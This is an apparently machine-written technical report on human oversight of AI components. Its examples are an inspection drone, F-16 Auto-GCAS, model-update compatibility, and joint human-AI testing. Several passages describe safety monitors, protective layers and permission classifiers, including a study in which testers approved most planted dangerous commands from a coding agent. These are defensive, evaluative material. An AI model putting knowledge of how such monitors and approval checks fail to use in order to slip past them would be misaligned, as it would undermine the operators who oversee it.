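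A protective layer can also make operators less attentive or less skilled, even if it doesn't make them bolder. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports a US safety committee's warning that relying too much on autopilots and losing hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes into terrain. Autopilots do much more of the flying than Auto-GCAS does, so the warning is weaker evidence about a layer that rarely acts.

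### Who can switch it off

Stopping the drone and disabling its protective layer are both overrides. Stopping usually makes the flight safer, so the operator needs to be able to do it at once. Disabling the layer should be harder because it removes a safeguard.

An F-16 pilot can override Auto-GCAS or switch it off. This is reasonable because the pilot may know of dangers that the system cannot detect. For example, Auto-GCAS protects against collisions with the ground, but avoiding other aircraft requires a separate system. The pilot may also have to fly in ways that the designers did not foresee.

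The case for letting the drone operator disable the layer is much weaker. Nobody is aboard, the operator sees the line only through a camera, and a false intervention usually costs a few minutes. The company could divide the authority like this:

| Action | Who may take it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the drone or switch off the planner | Operator | None |
| Choose a different escape route during an intervention | Operator | The route must lead away from the line |
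| Resume the flight after an intervention | Operator | The screen has shown the reason, and the drone is clear of the boundary |
| Disable the layer for one flight | Head of electrical safety | The line is switched off, and the layer turns back on for the next flight |

The second row covers cases in which the normal response is itself dangerous, such as hovering in the path of a helicopter. The rule in the last row keeps a temporary exception from becoming permanent if someone forgets to turn the layer back on. The company should log every use of these powers. If operators often ask to disable the layer, it is probably intervening unnecessarily.

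### The EU's oversight requirement

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
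- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment. For AI in products that already need safety approval under EU law, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The Act excludes military systems such as Auto-GCAS.

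Article 14 gives people power over the AI system, but it does not specify who may disable a separate protective layer. Halting the system is safe only if the designers have provided a safe state, which for the drone is a hover the battery can sustain. The requirement to make operators aware of over-reliance is the hardest to test, because a warning in the manual might formally satisfy it without changing how operators behave.

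### Handing back control

Auto-GCAS returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Lockheed Martin describes a student pilot who passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system rolled the F-16 upright, and the pilot came round during the recovery and pulled up harder. The design therefore had to let the pilot add to the recovery while the system was still flying it.

A brief recovery is not enough if the pilot stays incapacitated. Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for civil aircraft, lands the aircraft itself, so it does not need to hand control back in the air. In October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had it, but Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports only one recorded real-world activation, which was successful. One success is little evidence of how often the system would fail.

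While the drone hovers, the operator has time to understand what happened. The planner should not resume automatically, because it might propose the same approach again. The screen should show why the monitor intervened and offer a choice of a new route, manual flight or a return to base. If the operator doesn't respond, the drone should return to base while it still has enough charge.

### How many units one person can supervise

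Each additional drone brings more interventions for the operator to deal with. The US Air Force faces this problem with the combat drones it plans to fly alongside crewed fighters, under the command of the fighters' pilots. It wants at least 500 of them by 2032. On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition official, told a conference that operators already faced an overwhelming mental load and that connecting everything could "risk drowning people in the data". Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, notes that proposed ratios range from three to eight drones per fighter, but it is unclear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage.

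Cropsey wants the decisions left to pilots to be simple and intuitive. A better display may help, but the number of drones one person can supervise also depends on how often each drone needs attention. Suppose each inspection drone flies ten segments an hour, its monitor performs as in the table above, and the operator needs five minutes to handle each intervention.

| Drones per operator | Average time between interventions | Chance that another drone needs help during an intervention |
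|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 hours | – |
| 3 | 1.6 hours | 3% |
| 8 | 36 minutes | 12% |
| 8, with only 0.1% of safe segments flagged | 6.3 hours | 1% |

With eight drones, reducing false interventions does more to prevent overlaps than removing five drones. But these figures assume that interventions are independent. A gust front can reach every drone at once, and a bad update can affect every drone running the same planner. The company should therefore base the number of drones on the worst hour it expects rather than the average one.

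It should also account for what happens to a drone while it waits. An inspection drone can hover for several minutes, so a short queue may be acceptable. A combat drone travelling at high speed may not be able to wait, so its own protective layer must keep it safe until the pilot is free.

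## Updating a system that operators have already learned

An update that makes an AI component more accurate can still leave its operator worse off. Operators learn from experience which outputs to accept and which to check. If the new version fails in different cases, operators keep accepting outputs that have become less reliable and checking others that have improved.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes new errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these errors and may make the wrong decision for some of them.

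### An update halfway through a game

Bansal and colleagues tested this effect with a game. Online workers judged whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The true answers were random, so workers could not learn to judge the objects on their own. They could accept Marvin's answer or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16.

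Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who accepted every answer would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, players had to learn which visible features, such as being a blue square, marked the objects Marvin got wrong. A player who knew the pattern could compute those objects, accept the rest and average 3.2 cents a round.

At round 75, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Different groups of players received different updates:

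- **Same errors.** The pattern stayed as it was.
- **Compatible.** The pattern became narrower, for example from blue squares to small blue squares, so Marvin made no new errors.
- **Incompatible.** The new pattern included objects that Marvin had previously got right.

After the incompatible update, players did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin. Their results fell at first and then levelled out as they learned the new pattern. The compatible update improved results.

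A player who had learned nothing and accepted every answer would have gained 1 cent a round from any of the updates. Only players who had learned where Marvin failed could earn less after an update. Relearning was fairly easy in this game because the errors followed a simple rule and players saw the result of every choice. An operator who waits weeks for feedback would probably take much longer to relearn.

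### Measuring and improving compatibility

Bansal and colleagues measure an update with a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

A compatible update makes no new errors and has a compatibility score, C, of 1. Later research often calls a new error a negative flip. If engineers calculate the negative flip rate as a share of the cases the old version got right, it equals 1 − C.

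To find out whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates, the researchers trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000. They did this for predictions of hospital deaths, reoffending and loan defaults, using two types of model. The second model was always better at ranking cases by risk, but its compatibility score, the share of the first model's correct cases that it also got right, ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. A model trained on 200 examples is very weak, and some of its correct answers were probably luck, so an update between two well-trained versions should usually preserve more of the old version's correct answers.

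Developers can improve compatibility by changing the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise:

new loss = L + λ × D

L is the ordinary loss for a case. D equals L if the old version got the case right and 0 if it got it wrong. The developers choose λ, which sets how much extra weight new errors receive. Suppose the new model gives the correct answer a probability of 60%. A common form of L is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0.51. With λ = 2, the loss is still 0.51 if the old version was wrong, but 1.53 if the old version was right. Training therefore gives more weight to preserving the old version's correct answers.

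The extra penalty usually lowers accuracy somewhat. In the experiments, accuracy fell little with the first improvements in compatibility and more with further ones. Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new model to match the old one's probabilities, but this worked less well because the new model also reproduced the old one's poorly calibrated confidence.

According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), later methods include combining several models, setting a maximum rate of negative flips during training, and keeping the old model so that software can choose between the old and new models' answers for each case. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns that new errors are most likely when an update adds categories, and can occur even where the old model was very confident. If the drone company taught an obstacle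 detector to recognise a new kind of obstacle, it should therefore recheck the kinds the detector already recognised.

### Updates to language models

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive releases of small language models. The table shows how accuracy changed on a hard multiple-choice test and on school mathematics, and what share of the old version's correct answers the new version got wrong.

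| Update | Multiple choice: accuracy change | Multiple choice: correct answers lost | School maths: accuracy change | School maths: correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 points | 27.4% | +9.2 points | 4.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 points | 29.3% | +3.1 points | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 points | 29.1% | +4.8 points | 8.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 points | 28.3% | +12.7 points | 23.6% |
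| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 points | 24.7% | +35.6 points | 4.9% |

After every update, the new version got wrong at least about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions that the old version had answered correctly, even when overall accuracy improved greatly. The old versions got only 28% to 42% of the questions right, so some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Losses were much smaller where the old version was already strong. Qwen 2.5 solved about nine in ten of the mathematics problems, and its successor failed on only 2.6% of those. These models date from 2023 to 2025 and are far weaker than current ones, so the percentages may not apply to a modern update. However, the results show that average accuracy is a poor guide to how many new errors an update introduces.

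On the multiple-choice test, the new errors appeared mostly in cases the old model found difficult, where operators were already careful, and the old model's low confidence predicted them fairly well. On programming tasks, low confidence was a poor predictor, sometimes no better than chance, so an operator who checked only the old model's uncertain answers would miss many of the new errors.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In one of the three cases they highlight, this recovered 29% of the lost answers and raised overall accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly, because the old model failed on some requests the new one would have got right. Sheng and Lu chose the warning signals after seeing the results, so a company would need to test its own signal before relying on this method.

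Replacing another part of the system can also cause new errors. *RAGFlip* (2026) studies upgrades to the retriever, which finds documents for a language model to read. An integrator should therefore check compatibility whenever a supplier replaces any learned part, even if the main model stays the same.

### The drone's new planner

Suppose the drone company retrains its route planner, and overall accuracy rises from 90% to 93%.

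| Wind | Share of segments | Old planner right | New planner right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm air | two thirds | 98% | 92% |
| Gusts | one third | 74% | 95% |
| Overall | all | 90% | 93% |

The operator has learned to accept segments in calm air and replan them in gusts. A bad segment still costs 20 units and replanning still costs 1, so with the new planner this habit costs

⅔ × 8% × 20 + ⅓ × 1 = 1.4 units per segment.

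| What the operator does | Cost with old planner | Cost with new planner |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Accept in calm air, replan in gusts | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Replan in calm air, accept in gusts | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Replan everything | 1.0 | 1.0 |

An operator who accepts everything benefits from the update, as did the players who had learned nothing about Marvin. But the update more than doubles the skilled operator's costs. At 50 segments a shift and five shifts a week, the extra 0.8 units per segment add up to 200 units a week, the cost of ten bad segments.

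Half of this increase comes from the operator's outdated habit and could be removed with better information, but the other half comes from the planner. Accepting is worthwhile only above the cost threshold of 95%, and the new planner is below that in calm air and exactly at it in gusts. Even a perfectly informed operator therefore incurs a cost of 1.0 unit, the same as an operator with no planner. The company should reject this update, because training and explanation cannot bring the cost back to 0.6.

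The compatibility score would not have given a clear warning. In a review of 200 calm and 100 gusty segments, the old planner would be right on 270. The new one would be wrong on 21, at least 12 of them new errors, so the score would be between 0.92 and 0.96. That is far better than any score in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, but the new errors are mostly in calm air, where the operator accepts the planner's proposals without replanning.

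Bansal and colleagues have a stricter definition that fits this problem better. They call an update locally compatible if it makes no new errors on cases where a particular user trusts the component. New errors in gusts would not add to this operator's loss, because the operator replans those segments anyway. An update that kept 98% accuracy in calm air, made no new errors there, and reached 83% in gusts would also be right 93% of the time overall, and the operator's loss would still be 0.6.

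Developers can aim for this by giving more weight to the cases a user meets. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) give the example of a doctor who specialises in facial moles. An update raises an AI's accuracy on all moles from 70% to 90% but lowers it on facial moles to 60%. The researchers changed the retraining loss to emphasise one user's cases, which improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average and by more than 300% for one user. In one experiment, however, the personalised version chosen for each user had a worse trade-off for three of the ten users.

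Personal versions also make it harder for colleagues to learn from each other. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes a doctor who works at two hospitals that update the same diagnostic system separately, so the two copies may give different diagnoses for identical patients. Similarly, if every drone operator had a different planner, one operator's warning might be wrong for another. The company could instead weight the retraining loss towards calm air for everyone, since all its operators accept segments there.

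### Telling operators what has changed

Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where users can't tell why a new version answers the same case differently from the old one. Ordinary explanations don't solve this, because they describe only the current version. Users may also assume the newer answer is better.

One proposed remedy is an update card, a short notice that lists changes in performance, training data and known limits. Hatherley doubts that this will help much, because cards would be impractical for a system that changes every other day, they add to users' workload, and general figures do not explain why a particular answer changed. The last objection matters less for the drone, because the operator mainly needs to know whether to accept or replan in each kind of wind. The card could state the recommended action for each kind of wind and highlight any that had changed.

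Examples can also help, depending on which ones the company chooses. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) asked 280 people to correct a simulated agent as it collected coloured balls and avoided lava. After each of five rounds of feedback, the agent received an update that could make it better or worse. Some participants saw the old and new versions side by side on the board they had just corrected, while others saw them on the board where the versions' scores differed most.

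When an update made the agent worse overall, people who saw the familiar board chose the better version only 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those who saw the board with the largest difference. Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw, so asking operators whether they liked an explanation would not have revealed the problem. The researchers had told participants that updates could do harm, but that warning was evidently not enough to make people notice when one did.

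The participants were not experts, and the best way to choose examples may be different for the drone. The two planners differ most in gusts, where the new one is 21 percentage points better. An operator who saw only examples from gusts would think the update was excellent. The company should show examples from each condition, starting with calm air, because the operator now needs to act differently there.

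### Freezing, batch updates and continuous adaptation

The company could freeze the planner after training, update it in announced batches, or let it adapt continuously within declared bounds.

Freezing the planner preserves what operators have learned, but its reliability may still drift as conditions change. Accepting the frozen planner's plans in calm air remains worthwhile until its reliability there falls below 95%. The operator's old habit would become as expensive as it is with the new planner only if that reliability fell to 92%. The company can therefore tolerate some decline, but only if it keeps measuring reliability. Freezing also leaves known faults in place, which is hard to justify when a fault is dangerous.

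With batch updates, engineers can reject a bad version before release or return to the old one if problems appear later. How often they should release updates depends on how quickly people can learn about each version. In the earlier review, it took 200 calm segments, 196 of them good, for the lower end of the interval for the planner's reliability to reach 95%. One operator flies about 167 calm segments a week. If the company relied on that operator's flights alone, weekly retraining would replace each version before anyone had enough evidence to accept it. Replaying recorded flights through the planner would provide evidence sooner, but the operator would still have to relearn the planner's weak points every week.

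In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should judge a system over a whole sequence of interactions with its users rather than by single outputs. By that standard, the relearning that each update requires of operators counts against it. A small gain in accuracy may not outweigh that relearning, especially if the next update arrives before operators have adjusted.

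Continuous adaptation makes the most sense when conditions change faster than a company can prepare updates, or when operators don't need to predict the part that changes. For example, the drone could keep adjusting its estimate of battery wear, because the operator only needs to know how much flying time remains. Letting the route planner adapt continuously would be riskier, since the operator has to judge the routes it proposes.

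If the planner adapts continuously, the company has to declare bounds useful to the operator. A minimum overall accuracy of 90% would have allowed the harmful update. The distance limit would have kept the drone away from the conductor but not prevented other bad segments. A more useful bound would require at least 95% reliability in calm air, measured on a fixed set of recorded segments before each change takes effect. If a change failed the test, the drone would keep the last version that passed. The bound would be only as good as the recorded segments, and a planner that kept adapting to pass the same test might eventually fit those segments better than new ones.

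| Policy | What to tell operators |
|---|---|
| Frozen | Which conditions the company tested, and which signs suggest that conditions have changed |
| Announced batches | Before the shift, the new version's reliability in each condition and any change in when to accept or replan |
| Continuous within bounds | What may change, what will stay the same, and what the system does if it can't stay within its bounds |

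For the drone, announced batches of updates every few months are probably the best choice. The company should install them between shifts and make an exception for urgent safety fixes. Operators can then use the same version long enough to learn it, and the company can still adapt the planner to new seasons and equipment.

### Planned changes to medical devices

Regulators face a similar choice. Requiring a new approval for every change delays useful updates, but if they require none, the product in use may differ greatly from the one they approved.

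The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles changes to AI-enabled devices through predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new application for each one. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended modifications and the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and should include an assessment of their impact.

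The FDA first issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024). It issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025, also as final guidance. Brown and Szewczyk, in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), note that the guidance also covers labelling and quality systems, and that some modifications still need a new submission.

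The drone company could write the same kind of plan, although the FDA has no authority over drones. It might allow retraining on new flights over the same types of power line, require tests in each wind condition, and assess how operators would need to change their behaviour. Like the bound on a continuously adapting planner, the plan's acceptance test should set a minimum reliability for calm air as well as an overall minimum.

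### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act judges later changes to a high-risk system against its conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The provider must then assess the system again. If another company makes such a change, that company can become the provider and take on all the provider's duties. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider specified and assessed in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

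*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, discusses several borderline cases. In one, a retailer uses a system to rank job applicants. Using it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, with new kinds of data and a new video-analysis feature, would probably be a substantial modification. It is less clear whether the modification would be substantial if the retailer only retrained the system on recent applications, or lowered the score needed to reach the shortlist. CERRE points out that providers can influence the answer by deciding how broadly to define the original assessment.

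Another of its examples shows why looking at one component is not enough. A hospital uses an AI to estimate patients' risk before surgery, and a second system, which monitors patients for deterioration afterwards, uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds. The first system's supplier releases a planned update that improves accuracy for elderly patients. The update probably isn't a substantial modification, but it changes the scores that the second system receives, so the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has altered the second system.

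Much like the second system, operators have adjusted to the old version's output. An update that is legally permitted under an approved plan can therefore still disrupt how they use the component, and they may not be ready for it.

These rules, like the Act's oversight requirement, have been postponed to late 2027 or 2028. In June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification, so integrators should check for newer guidance before classifying a change.

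### Learned and learning systems in aviation

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, it calls for different assurance methods for each. Urban Air Mobility News reports that the FAA says engineers can establish a learned system's safety during design and validation. Evidence from those stages does not cover changes that a learning system makes afterwards.

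Under this distinction, a planner that the company retrains in batches is a learned system between updates, and each new version needs its own evidence. A planner that adjusts itself in flight is a learning system, even if each adjustment is small.

The roadmap sets a direction but doesn't give manufacturers a complete way to certify either kind. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning for aircraft with confidence. According to Unmanned Airspace, the FAA wants to gain early experience with experimental aircraft and small drones, where it accepts a lower level of assurance than for scheduled passenger flights. Companies that fly inspection drones may therefore have to work out how to manage learning systems well before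 airlines do.

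## Testing operator and system together, and monitoring them in service

A joint test measures how an operator, an AI component and its protective layer perform together on the same task. Testing the parts separately is cheaper, but parts that work well alone can perform badly together. With the drone company's original planner, the average penalty ranged from 0.6 to 2.4 units per segment, depending only on which proposals the operator accepted.

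Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, simulated an uncrewed vehicle crossing a minefield while a drone filmed the road ahead. Either a human or an AI decided whether each road looked clear and which one to take. The AI was faster, but its accuracy varied more with the terrain. The researchers kept technical performance constant and changed only how the human and the AI worked together. In one version the human approved the AI's classifications, and in another the AI could overrule the human if it was clearly more confident.

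The results often fell outside the range between human alone and AI alone, so an engineer who had tested only those two could not have predicted them. Enlarging the map while keeping the density of mines the same also changed how some arrangements compared with others. The humans in this study were simulated. One rule made the simulated human less demanding after each correct AI answer and more demanding after the vehicle hit a mine. The study therefore shows that the arrangement matters, but not which one would work best with real people.

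### Designing a joint test

Test participants should resemble the operators who will do the job, including the newest and least confident. Engineers who built the planner are poor substitutes because they know its weak points too well. The AI company Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that users' expertise in the subject affected how much the agent did and how often sessions succeeded.

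The test also needs planted failures, because real ones are too rare to show whether operators catch them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test, for which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Claude Code asked for their permission before it ran commands, and once per session the researchers replaced a request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

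Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A test that plants failures only in the first half-hour will therefore overestimate how often operators catch them.

The classifier missed 116 commands, and people caught only 6 of those. Adding human review of every command would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic published these results to support making the classifier the default, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they had no project of their own to lose. Even so, a safeguard that asks a person's permission dozens of times a day should be tested this way before anyone relies on it.

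The operator should be able to notice each planted failure with the information available at work. For the drone, the wind display could freeze on "calm" while the camera picture shakes, or a conductor missing from the map could appear on camera. The test should also include conditions near the limits, such as wind on the border between calm and gusty, and routes that pass close to the 6.5-metre boundary.

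Suppose 12 operators each fly four simulated shifts of 50 segments, with one planted failure per shift. The company could set these pass marks, leaving the planted failures out of the first three:

| Measure | Pass mark | What failing it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Average penalty per segment | 0.7 units or less | The planner saves little compared with replanning everything |
| Calm segments accepted | At least 95% | Under-reliance |
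| Gusty segments replanned | At least 95% | Over-reliance |
| Planted failures caught | At least 44 of 48 | Operators are not watching, or the display hides the problem |

Catching 44 of 48 puts the lower end of the 95% interval at 80%, if the failures are independent. The company should also check whether the misses come from one or two people, who may need more training.

A pass mark for the outcome is not enough by itself. If gusts happened to affect only one segment in 20 during the test, an operator who accepted everything would average 0.64 units and pass, but would average 2.0 units in the usual mix of weather.

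### The X-62A flights

The best-known flight tests of learned agents used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified so that engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft. The US Air Force Test Pilot School flew it for DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which also used L-29 jets to measure pilots' trust in AI.

The agents had learned to dogfight in simulation, where they won all five fights against human pilots. According to Defense News, their developers had not yet trained them to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft. The agents first flew the real jet in December 2022. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems in those flights but some differences from the simulated results.

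By September 2023, the X-62A team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights, sometimes loading new software in flight. The tests ended with two weeks of practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes how the X-62A began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose passes, in which the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. Safety pilots aboard could disengage the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights.

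DARPA's programme manager said the purpose was to show that people could test such agents safely in air combat. The flights are good evidence that a team can do this while it keeps changing a learned controller quickly, if the team increases the difficulty in steps and keeps a separate way to switch the controller off.

The X-62A tests provide much less evidence about whether any particular agent is reliable. The team flew several agents and kept changing them, so no single version built up much of a record. The Air Force and DARPA also declined to say how often the AI beat the human pilot. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the tests left out real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries and missions other than air-to-air combat.

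The dogfights also do not show how well ordinary pilots would supervise an agent. The people aboard were there to watch the AI and switch between agents, whereas a pilot in service would also have a mission to run. DARPA planned separate flights in the X-62A to study how pilots calibrate their trust.

Test flights can also rely on precautions that are not available in service. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analysed the safety of a proposed formation flight with a neural-network controller. Engineers would plan every scenario and try it in simulation first, a safety pilot would watch throughout, and a human would fly the aircraft to and from the test area. The analysis covered only part of what an operational system would need.

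### Collaborative Combat Aircraft in 2026

The US Air Force is also flight-testing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones it plans to fly alongside its crewed fighters. General Atomics makes one, the YFQ-42A, and Anduril makes another, the YFQ-44A.

| Date in 2026 | Trial |
|---|---|
| July | The YFQ-44A carries out a live-fire test |
| Summer | Both types fly alongside crewed fighters, whose pilots do not control them |
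| Early October | An F-22 pilot directs one YFQ-44A in flight |
| November | Reports of the first formation flight with several of the aircraft, using Shield AI's software |
| 1 December | The Air Force publicises a successful YFQ-42A live-fire test |
| 3 December | The Air Force confirms that the aircraft have left for their first large exercise |

*F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in the October trial, the F-22 pilot gave high-level instructions and the drone's software worked out how to carry them out. The trial used one pilot and one drone, so it could not show what happens when several drones need attention at once. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the formation flights included tactics for fighting beyond visual range. The YFQ-42A's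 live-fire test leads into a validation event in December, according to *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (DefenseScoop, 2026).

The large exercise, Emerald Flag, is the closest of these trials to a joint test. Trevithick and Altman (2026) report in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that two aircraft of each type flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida to take part. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, who helps run the unit preparing the drones for service, said in September that small steps like this are where "you get the intangibles like trust". Stassis (2026) reports in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, likewise argued in July that people have to build a basis for trust through simulations and exercises.

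Both are right that pilots need experience with the drones, but a series of successful demonstrations will raise pilots' trust even if the drones are unreliable in harder conditions. Exercises would calibrate trust better if they included planted failures, such as a drone that loses its data link or misreads an instruction, and measured how soon the pilot noticed. The need for such exercises is becoming urgent because the Air Force has already ordered production batches of both types.

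### How many trials a safety claim needs

Joint tests can reveal common problems, but they are a poor way to prove that rare ones are rare. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs so many trials that a system failing at exactly that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

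0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the failure rate. For the drone, a failure is a segment on which it breaches the distance limit. One operator flies 250 segments a week.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free segments needed | Time for one operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Just over a week |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 12 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2.3 years |

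If the company retrains the planner every week, one operator will never fly enough segments with any version to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Twelve operators could fly enough in a week, but the next version would arrive just as they finished. A single failure would raise the number of segments needed to about 4,740. To rule out the same failure rate in gusts, which affect a third of segments, the company would need about 9,000 segments in all.

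Good systems also fail this test fairly often. A drone that breaches the limit in one of every 10,000 segments on average, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has a 26% chance of at least one breach in 2,995 segments.

Even if safety pilots had no need to intervene on any of the X-62A's 21 flights, that record would be compatible, by the same formula, with a need to intervene on up to 13% of flights. That figure would also apply to the mix of agents and software versions flown, not to the final version alone.

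### Resting the claim on the protective layer

The company can reduce the number of trials by splitting the claim in two:

chance of a breach = chance of an unsafe proposal × chance that the protective layer fails to stop it

Suppose the new planner proposes no unsafe segment in 299 trials. Separately, engineers send the drone towards the boundary 299 times, and the layer stops it every time. These results put the chance of an unsafe proposal and the chance that the layer fails to stop the drone each below 1 in 100, so a breach should happen on fewer than 1 in 10,000 segments. That takes 598 trials instead of 29,956. The confidence is lower, at about 90%, because either bound could be wrong.

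The company does not have to repeat the 299 forced approaches every week. As in the Simplex architecture, the layer works the same way whichever planner proposes the routes, so its record keeps growing while the planner changes. The safety claim should therefore rest mainly on the layer, and the weekly test of the planner can be small. If the company changes the brakes, the sensors or the layer's software, it has to repeat the forced approaches.

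Forced approaches are a weak test if they don't resemble the ones the planner will cause. A new planner might approach the line faster or from a different angle than the engineers tried. The engineers should therefore concentrate on the hardest cases the layer is meant to handle, including full speed in gusts.

Engineers have run a small test of this kind on the X-62A itself. In September 2024, human pilots flew it with a protective layer that blended their commands with those of a backup controller. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports success on all 14 test points, including some on which the pilots deliberately attacked the limits. An aggressive pilot is a reasonable stand-in for a faulty AI, because the layer has to correct a dangerous command whoever gives it. The test showed that the layer can work, but it was too small to establish how often the layer fails, since 14 successes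 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%.

At the Systems Engineering Research Center's September 2025 workshop, Matthew Harris presented the same approach for drones controlled by a large language model. His team's layer watches for violations, such as leaving a permitted area, and intervenes independently of the model. According to the center's report, the layer predicted and prevented violations in live flights.

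### Searching for failures

Random tests waste most of their effort on easy cases. If the dangerous combinations of conditions make up 1 in 10,000 of those tested, 300 random tests have only a 3% chance of hitting one. Jon Vigil of OptTek Systems told the workshop about methods that search for failures deliberately. They treat the model as a black box, and use each result to choose a more dangerous test. For the drone, the search could work like this:

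1. Engineers choose what to vary, such as wind speed, gust direction, approach speed and the operator's reaction time.
2. They define a score. Here it is the smallest distance between the drone and the boundary during a simulated flight, with a negative score for crossing it.
3. The program runs a few dozen flights spread across the range of conditions.
4. It fits a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, which estimates the score for untested conditions and how uncertain each estimate is.
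5. It runs the next flight where the estimated score is low or very uncertain, then updates the model and repeats.

The result is a list of failures and a map of where safe conditions end. Engineers can use the map to set the operating conditions, and the failures to retrain the planner or train operators. If the search also includes the operator's reaction time, it can find joint failures, such as a gust that is dangerous only if the operator takes more than four seconds to respond.

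The company cannot use the search to estimate how often failures will happen, because the search picks dangerous conditions on purpose. Its successful trials also do not count towards the 2,995. The search works best when the score gets gradually worse as conditions approach a failure. It may miss the isolated failures that learned components sometimes have, so a search that finds nothing is only modest evidence of safety.

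### A qualification process for learning agents

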